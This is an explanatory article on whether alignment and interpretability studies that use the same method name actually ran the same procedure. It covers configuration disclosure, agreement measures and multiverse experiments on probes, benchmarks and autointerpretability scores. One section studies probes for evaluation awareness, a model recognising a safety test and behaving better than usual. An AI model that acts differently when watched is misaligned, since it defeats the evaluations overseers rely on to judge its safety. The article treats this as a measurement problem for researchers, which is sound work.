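# Measuring whether alignment researchers implement the same method: configuration disclosure, code comparison and reproduction

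## What it means for two studies to use the same method

Part of AI alignment research is checking whether AI systems do what their developers intend, and much of that checking relies on methods with short names, such as probing, patching and steering. Each name covers many procedures, because researchers must still choose prompts, settings, metrics and software. Two studies have nominal agreement when they give their method the same name. They have implementation-level agreement when the procedures they actually ran used the same choices, or different choices that someone has shown to give the same result. A reader who counts ten papers as support for one finding needs implementation-level agreement, but can often confirm only that the papers use the same name.

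### Three papers on one small network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) opens with a conflict from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. According to Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, a later paper showed that both were partly correct but not comparable, because of their methodology.

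All three papers trained small networks to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two of these reorderings and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. It has one hidden layer and outputs 120 scores, called logits, one per possible answer. A layer is one stage of the computation, and its activations are the numbers it produces for a given input.

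*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that such networks use linear algebra. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. According to the paper, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

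Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found that each hidden unit divided the permutations into blocks, known as cosets, such as all the permutations that send 1 to 5. A typical unit was inactive when the combined permutation fell in its block, and 25 facts of this type are enough to identify the answer. They found no sign of matrix lookup or matrix multiplication, apart from a one-dimensional case where the "matrix" is +1 or −1.

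*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then found structure that both papers had missed. The matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, and each unit's weights come from that set. Considering only how a single unit reads a single input, this structure is logically equivalent to the properties reported in the two earlier papers taken together. Both papers had therefore described individual units correctly, but neither had explained how the units combine to produce the answer.

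The training differed little between the two earlier studies. For five objects, both trained on 40% of all input pairs for 250,000 passes, with 128 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of 1.0. However, Chughtai and colleagues call their optimizer AdamW, while Stander and colleagues call theirs Adam. In the usual software, AdamW shrinks the weights directly, while Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales it, which could matter a good deal at a decay of 1.0. It is unclear from the text alone whether the optimizers differed or the wording was loose.

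The analyses differed much more. Chughtai and colleagues studied one main network in detail, projecting its weights and activations onto the directions that representation theory predicts, and then checked summary figures on other networks. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the five-object task. For each unit, they searched all 156 subgroups of the permutations for the one whose blocks best accounted for the unit's values. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used a different standard of evidence, under which an explanation should let a program guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network in less time than it takes to try every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues concede that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, and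 they claim to understand only about half of their own networks.

Lan and colleagues' phrase for these differences, "methodological inconsistencies", is therefore too broad. The papers report the same task and architecture and nearly the same training, but they disagree about what to measure after training and what counts as proof. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and the results went in the same direction as before, so those interventions could not have distinguished a right explanation from a wrong one.

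### Five levels of agreement

The case is easier to describe with a scale. Two studies can agree at any of these levels:

1. Name. Both call the method the same thing.
2. Stated configuration. A configuration is the full set of choices that fixes a run: data, prompts, layers, metric, software versions and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the researcher picks before training). Here the two papers report the same ones.
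3. Code. The two programs specify the same operations. Programmers point to an exact version of a program by its commit, a saved snapshot with its own identifier.
4. Executed computation. The machines carried out the same operations on the same numbers. This depends on the code and also on the hardware, the installed libraries and the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator and so fixes the network's random starting weights.
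5. Result. The studies report the same finding, including the conclusion they draw from the numbers.

Studies that agree at one level, such as the name of a method, can differ at the next, such as its configuration. Both of the earlier papers use ablation, removing part of a network to see what breaks, as evidence. Chughtai and colleagues removed mathematically defined directions from the weights and activations, while Stander and colleagues deleted whole units, chosen by how cleanly each one sorted permutations into blocks.

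Stated configurations can match while the code differs, because every description omits something. Wu and colleagues call their architecture identical to that of the earlier papers, and their formula for it includes an output bias, a constant added to each logit. The layer-by-layer description in Stander and colleagues does not include this bias, so a programmer working from it could easily leave the bias out. Wu and colleagues remark that the coset explanation never mentions the bias either, even though the models under study have one. Including the bias is an undisclosed choice, meaning a choice that someone needs to know to run the method but that the description does not state.

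The same code can also run differently. Chughtai and colleagues trained the five-object network from 50 seeds with the same data and architecture, and found that the networks learned different sets and numbers of representations. Even fixing the seed may not be enough to prevent variation. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) note in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* that rounding errors vary with hardware and with how a library implements an operation. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a study in which 16 training runs of LeNet5, an image-recognition network, ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. They call the runs identical in one passage and say in another that the seeds differed, so the figure is better evidence of how large the variation can be than of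 its cause.

Lastly, people can make the same measurement and report different findings. Chughtai and colleagues observed that the logits correlate with the traces their algorithm predicts, and took this as a sign of matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues observed the correlation too. They proved that a network which merely counts shared blocks would produce it as well. (Each team trained its own networks, so this is the same measurement on equivalent objects and not literally one computation.)

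The definition of implementation-level agreement allows some differences because they are harmless. Chughtai and colleagues added a bias to the hidden layer and saw little change. They also varied the layer's width from 32 to 256 units and found their algorithm in every network that learned the task. These differences are harmless according to their own analysis, which Stander and colleagues dispute.

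### What the name of a probe leaves open

Most alignment studies concern language models, which are far larger than the permutation networks but have the same basic parts. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. These vectors are the activations that researchers read or alter.

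A probe is a simple test for whether the activations carry some piece of information. The difference-of-means probe is about the simplest there is. To build one for deception, a researcher collects texts that show deception and texts that do not, records an activation vector h for each, and averages each group. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = mean(h, deceptive texts) − mean(h, honest texts)

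The score of a new text is the dot product w · h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. A high score counts as a detection. The formula has no hyperparameters at all, and one might expect two studies that use it to agree automatically. They need not, because the formula starts from vectors that somebody has already chosen how to collect:

- The prompt pair. The contrast could be between true and false statements, or between a model under instructions to be honest and one under instructions to lie. The two groups will also differ in topic, length or tone, and w absorbs those differences along with the intended one.
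- The layer rule. One researcher takes the middle layer, another takes whichever layer scores best. If the second researcher picks the layer on the same data that supply the reported score, the score comes out too high.
- The token pooling. A text has one vector per token, and the probe needs one per text. The last token, the average over all tokens, and the average over the model's reply alone are all reasonable.
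- The scoring set. The test texts may follow the same template as the texts that built the probe or come from somewhere quite different, and the metric may be accuracy at a fixed threshold or a measure that needs no threshold.

With three options for each of these four choices, one method name covers 3⁴ = 81 procedures. Experiments that deliberately vary the options can show how much they change the conclusion.

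The other common methods leave similar choices open. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a running model's activations to change its output; w itself can serve as one. The researcher must choose the layer at which to add the vector and how strongly to apply it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. The researcher training it must choose the size of the dictionary and how many features can be active at once.

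A circuit is a subset of a model's components that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Researchers often look for circuits by activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted version, copy one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. Lan and colleagues warn that measuring this recovery in probabilities instead of logits can change which components rank as important.

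### Rerun and reimplementation

Researchers can check a published result with a rerun, which executes the original code, or a reimplementation, which is new code written from the published description without using the original. A rerun carries over every undisclosed choice and bug, so a success shows that the code produces the reported numbers but is little evidence that the description is adequate. A reimplementation tests the description, but a failure is harder to interpret. Stander and colleagues wrote their own training code and could not find the matrix lookup that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. That might be because the lookup is not there, or because they searched for it differently. Rerunning the original analysis on the original network would help determine which.

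The literature has no settled terms for this distinction. Desai and colleagues report that a 2021 review by Odd Erik Gundersen examined 34 definitions of "reproducibility", "replication" and related terms and found none that everyone accepts. Some authors treat the words as synonyms. Others use "reproducible" to mean that the original code and data give the original result, and "replicable" to mean that new data give a similar finding. Still others reverse these definitions. Even a single study can be labeled both ways. In 2019 Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers. Desai and colleagues classify that work as independent reproduction, but Raff himself, writing with colleagues, classifies it as replicability and reserves "reproducibility" for a different team using the original code and data. "Rerun" and "reimplementation" are clearer terms because they specify whose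 code was run.

### Counting names, and the missing measure

If ten papers use a difference-of-means probe, a survey that counts names will record ten uses of one method, but this doesn't show that the field has converged on one implementation. Suppose each team picked independently, with each of the 81 versions above equally likely. Of the 45 possible pairs of papers, fewer than one on average would match on all four choices. Real teams copy each other's defaults, so true agreement is surely higher, but a count of names can't show how much higher.

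Configuration differences behind a shared method name matter most when results conflict, because nobody can then tell whether the models differ or the procedures do. When results agree despite different configurations, the variety strengthens the finding. A survey that records only method names cannot distinguish that situation from ten runs of the same script. Different names can also hide closely related methods, though this seems a smaller problem for claims of convergence. Chughtai and colleagues showed that an algorithm described in earlier work on modular addition, in terms of Fourier transforms and trigonometry, was a special case of their own.

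Alignment research has no standard measure of how closely two implementations agree. Lan and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability lacks even a standardized process for recording and comparing experimental practice across studies, and a measure would need such records. They propose a shared reviewing platform and suggest a common language for describing experiments, but the scoring they sketch rates the evidence for a claim rather than the similarity of two implementations. Gundersen's scheme comes closer to such a measure. As Desai and colleagues summarize it, the scheme classifies a reproduction by what the new team worked from (text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three) and by whether the outcome, the analysis or only the interpretation matches the original. It compares one reproduction with one original, so it cannot be applied until someone has attempted a reproduction.

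Researchers can come closest to quantifying whether two studies use the same method by running many configurations and comparing the results. The flip rate is the share of pairs of configurations that lead to different conclusions. The generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in a score that reflects what is being measured rather than how it is measured. Both measure how much the choices a method leaves open affect its results, but they don't identify which choices two particular papers made.

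## How agreement between implementations is scored

A reader can compare two papers by listing the choices the method leaves open and counting how many are the same in both, which requires only the texts. Other measures compare the procedures' outputs or the researchers' conclusions, and most of those require new runs. Scores can differ between measures, since two papers may share nearly every setting and still reach opposite conclusions.

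### Matching configurations field by field

Suppose three hypothetical papers, A, B and C, all use a difference-of-means probe to detect deception, and a reader records six fields of each paper's configuration.

| Field | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | instructions to lie or be honest | same as A | same as A |
| Layer rule | middle layer | middle layer | middle layer |
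| Scoring set | same template | same template | new template |
| Token pooling | average over all tokens | average over all tokens | not stated |
| Metric | AUROC | accuracy | AUROC |
| Place of the instruction | system prompt | user's message | start of the reply |

(AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.)

A and B match on four of six fields. C does not disclose its token pooling, and on the other five fields it matches A on three and B on two. On token pooling, C matches both A and B if it averaged over all tokens, and neither otherwise. The three pairs make 18 comparisons, so the mean agreement is between 9/18 (0.50) and 11/18 (0.61), and the three papers don't contain the information needed to narrow that range. If C had disclosed none of its six fields, the range would be 0.22 to 0.78.

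Skipping the blank and reporting 9 matches out of 16, or 0.56, would reward non-disclosure. If C also did not disclose its scoring set or where it places the instruction, A and C would match on three fields out of three.

Counting every field equally is another problem, because some choices hardly affect the result. A weighted score is easy to write down:

agreement = Σ w_f · m_f / Σ w_f

Here m_f is 1 if the papers match on field f and 0 if they don't, and w_f is the weight of the field. The weights are hard to find. One source is an experiment in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, under thousands of configurations that varied seven choices. For each choice, Mahale calculated how much less often two configurations led to different conclusions when they shared that choice. Mahale does not use these reductions as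 weights, but others could. The metric for judging a candidate circuit would then carry 54% of the total weight and the random seed 0.4%. Two studies that differ only in the metric would score 0.46, and two that differ only in the seed would score 0.996, whereas an unweighted count gives 0.86 in both cases.

Such weights hold only for the outcome that produced them. In the same experiment, the metric had almost no effect on circuit size, which depended mainly on how the researcher removed components and corrupted the prompts. Mahale also studied only one model and one task, so applying the weights to a deception probe would be a guess.

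Field matching has two weaknesses that weighting the fields cannot fix. Unless someone defines a distance between values, it treats layers 15 and 16 as just as different as layers 2 and 16. The score also depends on which fields someone chose to list. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) propose five reporting fields for studies in which one language model describes the features of a sparse autoencoder and another scores the descriptions. The fields are the text collection, the way of sampling examples, the number of random draws, the model that writes the descriptions, and a stability statistic. The stability statistic is a result, so only four fields are left to match, and the list omits the model that does the scoring.

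Two papers could match on all six fields in the table and still use different procedures, because some choices seem too small to list. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tried to recompute published scores for probes that detect whether a model recognizes a test. The published descriptions did not specify which layers to include, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, whether to shorten long prompts, or which characters mark the end of a line, so Noël had to decide.

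### Comparing outputs

Many interpretability methods return a set, such as the connections in a circuit or the ten most interpretable features. The usual measure of overlap between two sets is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of elements in both, divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 200 connections each that share 100 have a Jaccard similarity of 100/300, or 0.33.

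Whether that is high depends on the similarity expected by chance. Two random circuits that each contain k of a model's E connections have a similarity of roughly k/(2E − k). For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections in Mahale's analysis, this is 0.003 when k = 200. Van der Ben and colleagues divide the observed similarity by the chance value and call the ratio "lift". They suggest that researchers distrust a list of top features if its lift between repeated runs is below 2. This threshold is lenient, because two random top-ten lists from a pool of 250 features have a similarity of about 0.02, so two lists that share just one feature already pass.

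Jaccard similarity also penalizes differences in size. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 scores 0.1, although the same connections may rank as most important in both analyses. The measure ignores function too, so two circuits that do the same job score 0 if they share no connections.

One can test for that by running both circuits on the same examples and recording which ones each gets right. The raw rate of agreement is misleading here. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of examples even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

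κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. On this scale, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two circuits agree on 84% of examples and chance would give 82%, κ is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. Mahale found pairs of circuits that agreed on most examples yet had a kappa close to zero, because they were right about equally often but on different examples. Kappa is unstable when almost every answer is right, since it then depends on a few errors, and it is undefined when both circuits are always right.

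For numerical scores, the counterpart is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = var_between / (var_between + var_within)

Van der Ben and colleagues use it to test whether a feature keeps its interpretability score when part of the pipeline changes. Between-feature variance reflects lasting differences among features, and within-feature variance reflects how much one feature's score changes across conditions. They treat values under 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, and higher values as good.

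The ICC can reveal instability that averages hide. Suppose three features score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on one random draw of example texts, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on another. The average is 0.5 both times, so a paper that reported only the average would look perfectly reproducible. But the ranking has reversed, and each feature's own average across the two draws is 0.5, so there is no lasting difference among the features. The usual estimators can return a negative ICC in such cases. Van der Ben and colleagues found much the same pattern in real scores. They also caution that a low ICC across different text collections may not indicate instability, because a feature that responds to programming code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub.

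### Comparing conclusions

Readers mostly remember what a study concluded, and large differences in output may leave the conclusion unchanged. Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter and how many components take part, and then compared the statements. If N configurations produce the conclusions, and n_c of them lead to conclusion c, the flip rate is

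F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The fraction is the share of pairs that agree. The modal share is simpler: max(n_c)/N, the share of configurations behind the most common conclusion.

In an invented example, seven of ten configurations point to the early layers, two to the late layers and one to the middle. The sum is 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 0 = 44, so F = 1 − 44/90 = 0.51, and the modal share is 0.70. Although seven in ten configurations support the leading conclusion, two teams that chose configurations independently would disagree about half the time. Mahale proposes the modal share as a test for evidence that companies file with regulators. With a tolerance of α, at least 1 − α of the defensible configurations must support the filed claim. The example fails even at a tolerance of 20%.

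The maximum F depends on how many conclusions are possible. On a large grid with q possible conclusions, F cannot be much higher than 1 − 1/q, which is 0.50 for two conclusions and 0.89 for nine. An F of 0.45 is therefore nearly the worst possible result for a yes-or-no finding, but a middling one when there are nine possible answers. Whoever defines the conclusions has a good deal of influence over F, because merging categories can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

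To test whether a choice is responsible for disagreement, one can compute F only over pairs that share that choice. Suppose six of the ten configurations use one metric and all six point to the early layers, while the other four use a second metric and split into one early, two late and one middle. Of the 15 + 6 = 21 pairs with a common metric, 16 agree, so F falls from 0.51 to 5/21, or 0.24. Agreeing on the metric would therefore lower F by 0.27. The weights in the discussion of field matching come from this calculation.

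The pooled F can mislead when the configurations return objects of different sizes. Mahale's statements mention the size of the circuit, so some of the disagreement among them was about size. F fell steeply when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size. Mahale therefore recommends publishing the breakdown by size next to the pooled figure.

A simpler measure is available when the conclusion is a comparison, such as "model A is safer than model B". Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, count the configurations in which A scores higher (N+), those in which B does (N−), and the ties. The minority share of reversed verdicts is

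ρ = min(N+, N−) / N

where N is the number of configurations, ties included. With 48 configurations, 30 wins for A, 12 for B and 6 ties, ρ is 12/48, or 0.25. A quarter of the configurations would let an evaluator publish the opposite verdict. A value of zero means that no configuration reverses the order, though some may produce ties.

The maximum value of ρ is 0.5, and small grids reach it easily. With four configurations, any two-against-two split gives 0.5. Li and colleagues warn that such a value proves that a reversal exists but is weak evidence of how common reversals are. They also describe ρ as a lower bound on the share of pairs of configurations with opposite verdicts, 2·N+·N−/(N(N − 1)). The bound holds in the example, where the pairwise rate is 0.32, but it can fail when there are many ties. With one win for each model and 46 ties, ρ is 0.02 and the pairwise rate is below 0.001.

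Both F and ρ describe only the chosen grid. Li and colleagues say they picked theirs by hand and that it does not represent what the field does, so a ρ of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of published papers would report the reverse. Neither measure accounts for the size of a difference, so a reversal by a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as one by twenty points.

### Splitting up the variance

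Variance shares do use the size of differences. Noël borrows the generalizability coefficient from the theory of behavioural measurement and puts the model in the place of the person who takes a test. The implementations are different wordings of the prompts that build the probe, and the items are the texts that the probe scores. With k implementations and n samples of items, the coefficient is

var_m / (var_m + var_mw/k + var_mi/n + var_res/(kn))

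The variance due to real differences between models is var_m. The term var_mw is the interaction between model and implementation, and it is large when different implementations rank the models differently. The term var_mi is the interaction between model and items, and var_res is the remaining variance. An implementation that adds the same amount to every model's score contributes to none of these terms, because it does not change the ranking. Researchers who want to report the level of a score need the absolute coefficient, a stricter version that also counts such shifts as error.

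Set the four variances to 1, 4, 0.5 and 1. With one implementation and one sample of items, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 4 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.15. Averaging over more of either has very different effects:

| Implementations (k) | Item samples (n) | Denominator | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 + 0.5 + 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 4 + 0.05 + 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 | 0.50 |
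| 10 | 10 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.01 | 0.68 |

Using ten times as many items barely raises the coefficient, because the largest error term is the interaction with the implementation, and adding items does not reduce it. Even with unlimited items, the coefficient would reach only 0.20. A team with ten item samples would need 21 implementations to reach a conventional target of 0.80. Noël found this pattern in real probe scores, where most of the error came from the interaction between model and wording.

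The coefficient covers only the choices that the experiment varied. If ten teams reword the prompts but all use the same script, k is the number of wordings, and the script's defaults contribute nothing to the error. Noël therefore ran a separate analysis that treated the undisclosed pipeline choices as a separate source of variance.

How implementations are counted also matters. Noël combined six descriptions of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use, which makes 36 prompt pairs but only six independent texts of each type. Treating the pairs as 36 independent draws more than doubled the estimated coefficient.

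The coefficient also depends on which models are in the study. If var_m in the example were 10 instead of 1, with the error terms unchanged, the coefficient for a single implementation would rise from 0.15 to 0.65 without any improvement in the measurement. Noël saw this happen after adding a family of very small models, and declined to report the higher figure as a gain in reliability. The ICC has the same weakness because it is a similar ratio with a single error term. A coefficient from one set of models cannot be assumed to apply to another, and an estimate from only a handful of models is rough.

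### Deciding whether a number matches

A rerun usually ends with one number to set beside a published one, and the two are rarely identical. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, use a prediction interval to decide how close is close enough. Five people run the experiment independently. If x̄ is the mean of their results and s the standard deviation, the interval is

x̄ ± max(t · s · √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 · |x̄|)

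For a 95% interval from five runs, t is 2.78. The 1 under the root accounts for the variation of a new run, and the 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty in the mean of the five. The second term in the maximum sets a minimum tolerance of 1%, because five identical results would otherwise give a tolerance of zero.

Suppose the five results are 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. The mean is 72 and s is 1.58, so the 95% prediction interval runs from 67.2 to 76.8 and includes a published score of 75. A 95% confidence interval for the mean, from 70.0 to 74.0, would exclude 75, but it estimates the long-run average rather than where one more run might land. Wang and colleagues also apply a stricter 80% prediction interval, with t = 1.53. Its upper limit in this example is 74.7, so the published 75 would no longer match.

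Wang and colleagues use an experiment as a test only if its published number falls inside the interval, and a later attempt succeeds numerically if its result also falls inside. They don't measure the distance between the two numbers directly, so a published 67.5 and a new 76.5 would both pass despite being nine points apart. Noisy experiments have wide intervals, which makes them easier to match and makes a match less informative. A result above the upper limit rightly fails, because the aim is to repeat a measurement, not to improve on it.

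Results can also match when the procedures differ. Wang and colleagues write a result as Y = μ + D + ε, where μ is the expected result of the intended experiment, D is the shift caused by departing from it, and ε is random variation. D can be zero even when the procedure was wrong, because two departures can cancel out or a departure may have no effect on the average. They therefore require a separate check of the code and logs before counting a match as a success.

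### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on the question and on what the papers have made available.

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do two papers describe the same procedure? | Field matching, reported as a range | The texts |
| Did two analyses pick out the same components or features? | Jaccard similarity, relative to chance | Both sets of outputs |
| Do two circuits succeed on the same examples? | Cohen's kappa | Both circuits, run on one test set |
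| Would another defensible configuration change the conclusion? | Flip rate and modal share; minority share for a comparison of two models | A grid of configurations |
| Do scores still separate models or features when the implementation changes? | ICC for one source of variation, generalizability coefficient for several | The same models or features scored under every implementation |
| Does a rerun agree with a published number? | Prediction interval, with a check of the code and logs | Several independent runs |

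When ten papers all claim support for one finding, field matching is the natural place to start because it requires only the texts and locates the mismatches. It doesn't show whether a mismatch matters. Testing that requires varying the mismatched field and checking whether the conclusion reverses.

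## Experiments that run one named method in many versions

In six preprints from 2026, researchers ran this kind of test on a large scale. They took a method with a single name, ran it in many configurations that a competent researcher might choose, and recorded how much the results changed. Psychologists developed this design and call it a multiverse study. All six preprints use open models that are small by current standards, and most of the results below come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

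### Deciding which model scores higher

A safety test is of little use if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Researchers therefore look for evaluation awareness, a sign in the activations that the model has noticed a test. They usually use a difference-of-means probe, which subtracts the model's average activation on texts that read like ordinary use from its average on texts openly framed as evaluations. The model's score is how well the resulting direction separates new texts of the two kinds. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that this score rises with model size, but Archit Manek reported in 2026 that it falls. Noël tested whether the wording of the prompts alone could produce both results.

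The 36 prompt pairs each matched one of six descriptions of a test with one of six descriptions of ordinary use. All the pairs wrapped the same task texts, so two probes could differ only because of the wording around those texts. Noël scored the probes on 400 texts with four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so it runs from 0 (no separation) to 0.5 (perfect separation).

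Across the 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The three pairs below share one description of the test, in which an oversight team monitors the session, and differ only in their description of ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
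|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the agent prompt would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, but one who used the chat prompt would conclude the opposite. The chat result is weaker than its correlation of −0.82 suggests, because the three larger models score almost the same and the trend depends entirely on the smallest one.

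A correlation over four models can easily arise by chance, so Noël split the 400 texts in half 20 times and fitted each pair's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so the wording produces a repeatable slope on these four models. Four other models of the same sizes might still give different slopes. Two more model families also gave both signs, with 67% of the pairs positive across six sizes of Qwen3 and 83% across four sizes of OLMo-2. A researcher who picked a pair at random on OLMo-2 would get a negative slope about one time in six.

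Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores, and the generalizability coefficient for a study with one prompt pair and one sample of texts was 0.018. The OLMo-2 figures were higher, at 13.1% and 0.263, but the coefficient was still far below the conventional target of 0.80. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine prompt pairs if the models differ as much as the published scores imply. If they differ only as much as this experiment measured, the coefficient levels off at 0.54 no matter how many pairs a researcher adds.

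Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring pipeline, all consistent with one published description. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. It also affected how the models ranked. The coefficient was 0.526 with the pipeline fixed and 0.041 when the result had to hold across pipelines. Some of the variance may still be a shift common to all models, which would distort comparisons between papers but not the ranking within each paper. During the project, a format conversion also changed the invisible characters at the ends of a file's lines. The model then split the text into different tokens, and a headline correlation changed sign.

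Minor choices may change the ranking partly because these probes detect very little evaluation awareness. The "test" texts in the scoring set are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, and a classifier that used only word counts told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built probes with randomly flipped labels, which carry no information about evaluation, and these probes reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. A probe for something more distinct could well be more stable, but the experiment varied the wording only for evaluation awareness.

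Most published rankings of models come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Li and colleagues ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five alignment benchmarks. They varied the prompt template (4 options), the randomness of the model's word choice (3), the number of worked examples in the prompt (3) and the scoring rule (2). Free-text scoring extracts the answer from what the model writes, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Likelihood scoring takes the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the randomness setting has no effect and there are only 4 × 3 = 12. Four of the benchmarks allow both scoring rules and have 48 configurations each, while CrowS-Pairs allows only likelihood scoring and has 12. Across the three models, this gives 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 combinations of model, benchmark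 and configuration.

| Benchmark | Subject | Configurations | Largest share of reversed verdicts | Orderings of the three models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 48 | 48% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 48 | 44% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | implicit hate | 48 | 35% | 5 |
| XSTest | needless refusals | 48 | 29% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 12 | 25% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could publish the three models in any order by choosing among 48 configurations. This overstates how much the configuration matters, because an ordering counts as reachable if even one configuration produces it. If the configurations ranked the models at random, all six orderings would appear about 99.9% of the time. One of the six appears only at a temperature of 0.7, the setting with the most random word choice. The share of reversed verdicts is more informative, and on XSTest it was at most 29%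 for any pair of models.

The two scoring rules measure different things, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. On TruthfulQA, all 12 likelihood configurations ranked the models identically, while up to 36% of the free-text configurations reversed a verdict. Pooling the two rules raised that figure to 48%, so some of the disagreement arises because one benchmark name covers two measurements. Pooling does not explain the disagreement on XSTest, where the free-text configurations alone produced all six orderings of the models.

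Some reversals could also be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Each benchmark had at most 295 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about three percentage points, and any difference between two models, however small, counted as one beating the other. Li and colleagues checked for this on TruthfulQA in four configurations. Three random subsets of the questions put the models in the same order each time, apart from one tie.

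### Deciding which parts of a model matter

Similar problems arise when researchers study the parts of a single model. They often have one language model describe each feature of a sparse autoencoder, then score each description by how well a second model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Papers use these autointerpretability scores to compare autoencoder designs.

Van der Ben and colleagues varied four choices in this pipeline: the collection of texts (4 options), the random draw of example texts (5 draws), the model that writes the description (2 models) and the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases). They used two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature responds. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it classifies whether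 the marked words are responsible for the activation. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the description. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when features keep their relative scores. Each cell lists the value for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
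| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Randomly drawing a new set of ten texts from the 100 that most activate a feature almost completely reshuffled the order of the features. Few researchers would think of this draw as a methodological choice. Paraphrasing a description had much less effect on every score except fuzzing, so the other scores do seem to respond to the description's meaning. However, the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, and van der Ben and colleagues warn that this may make the result look better than it is.

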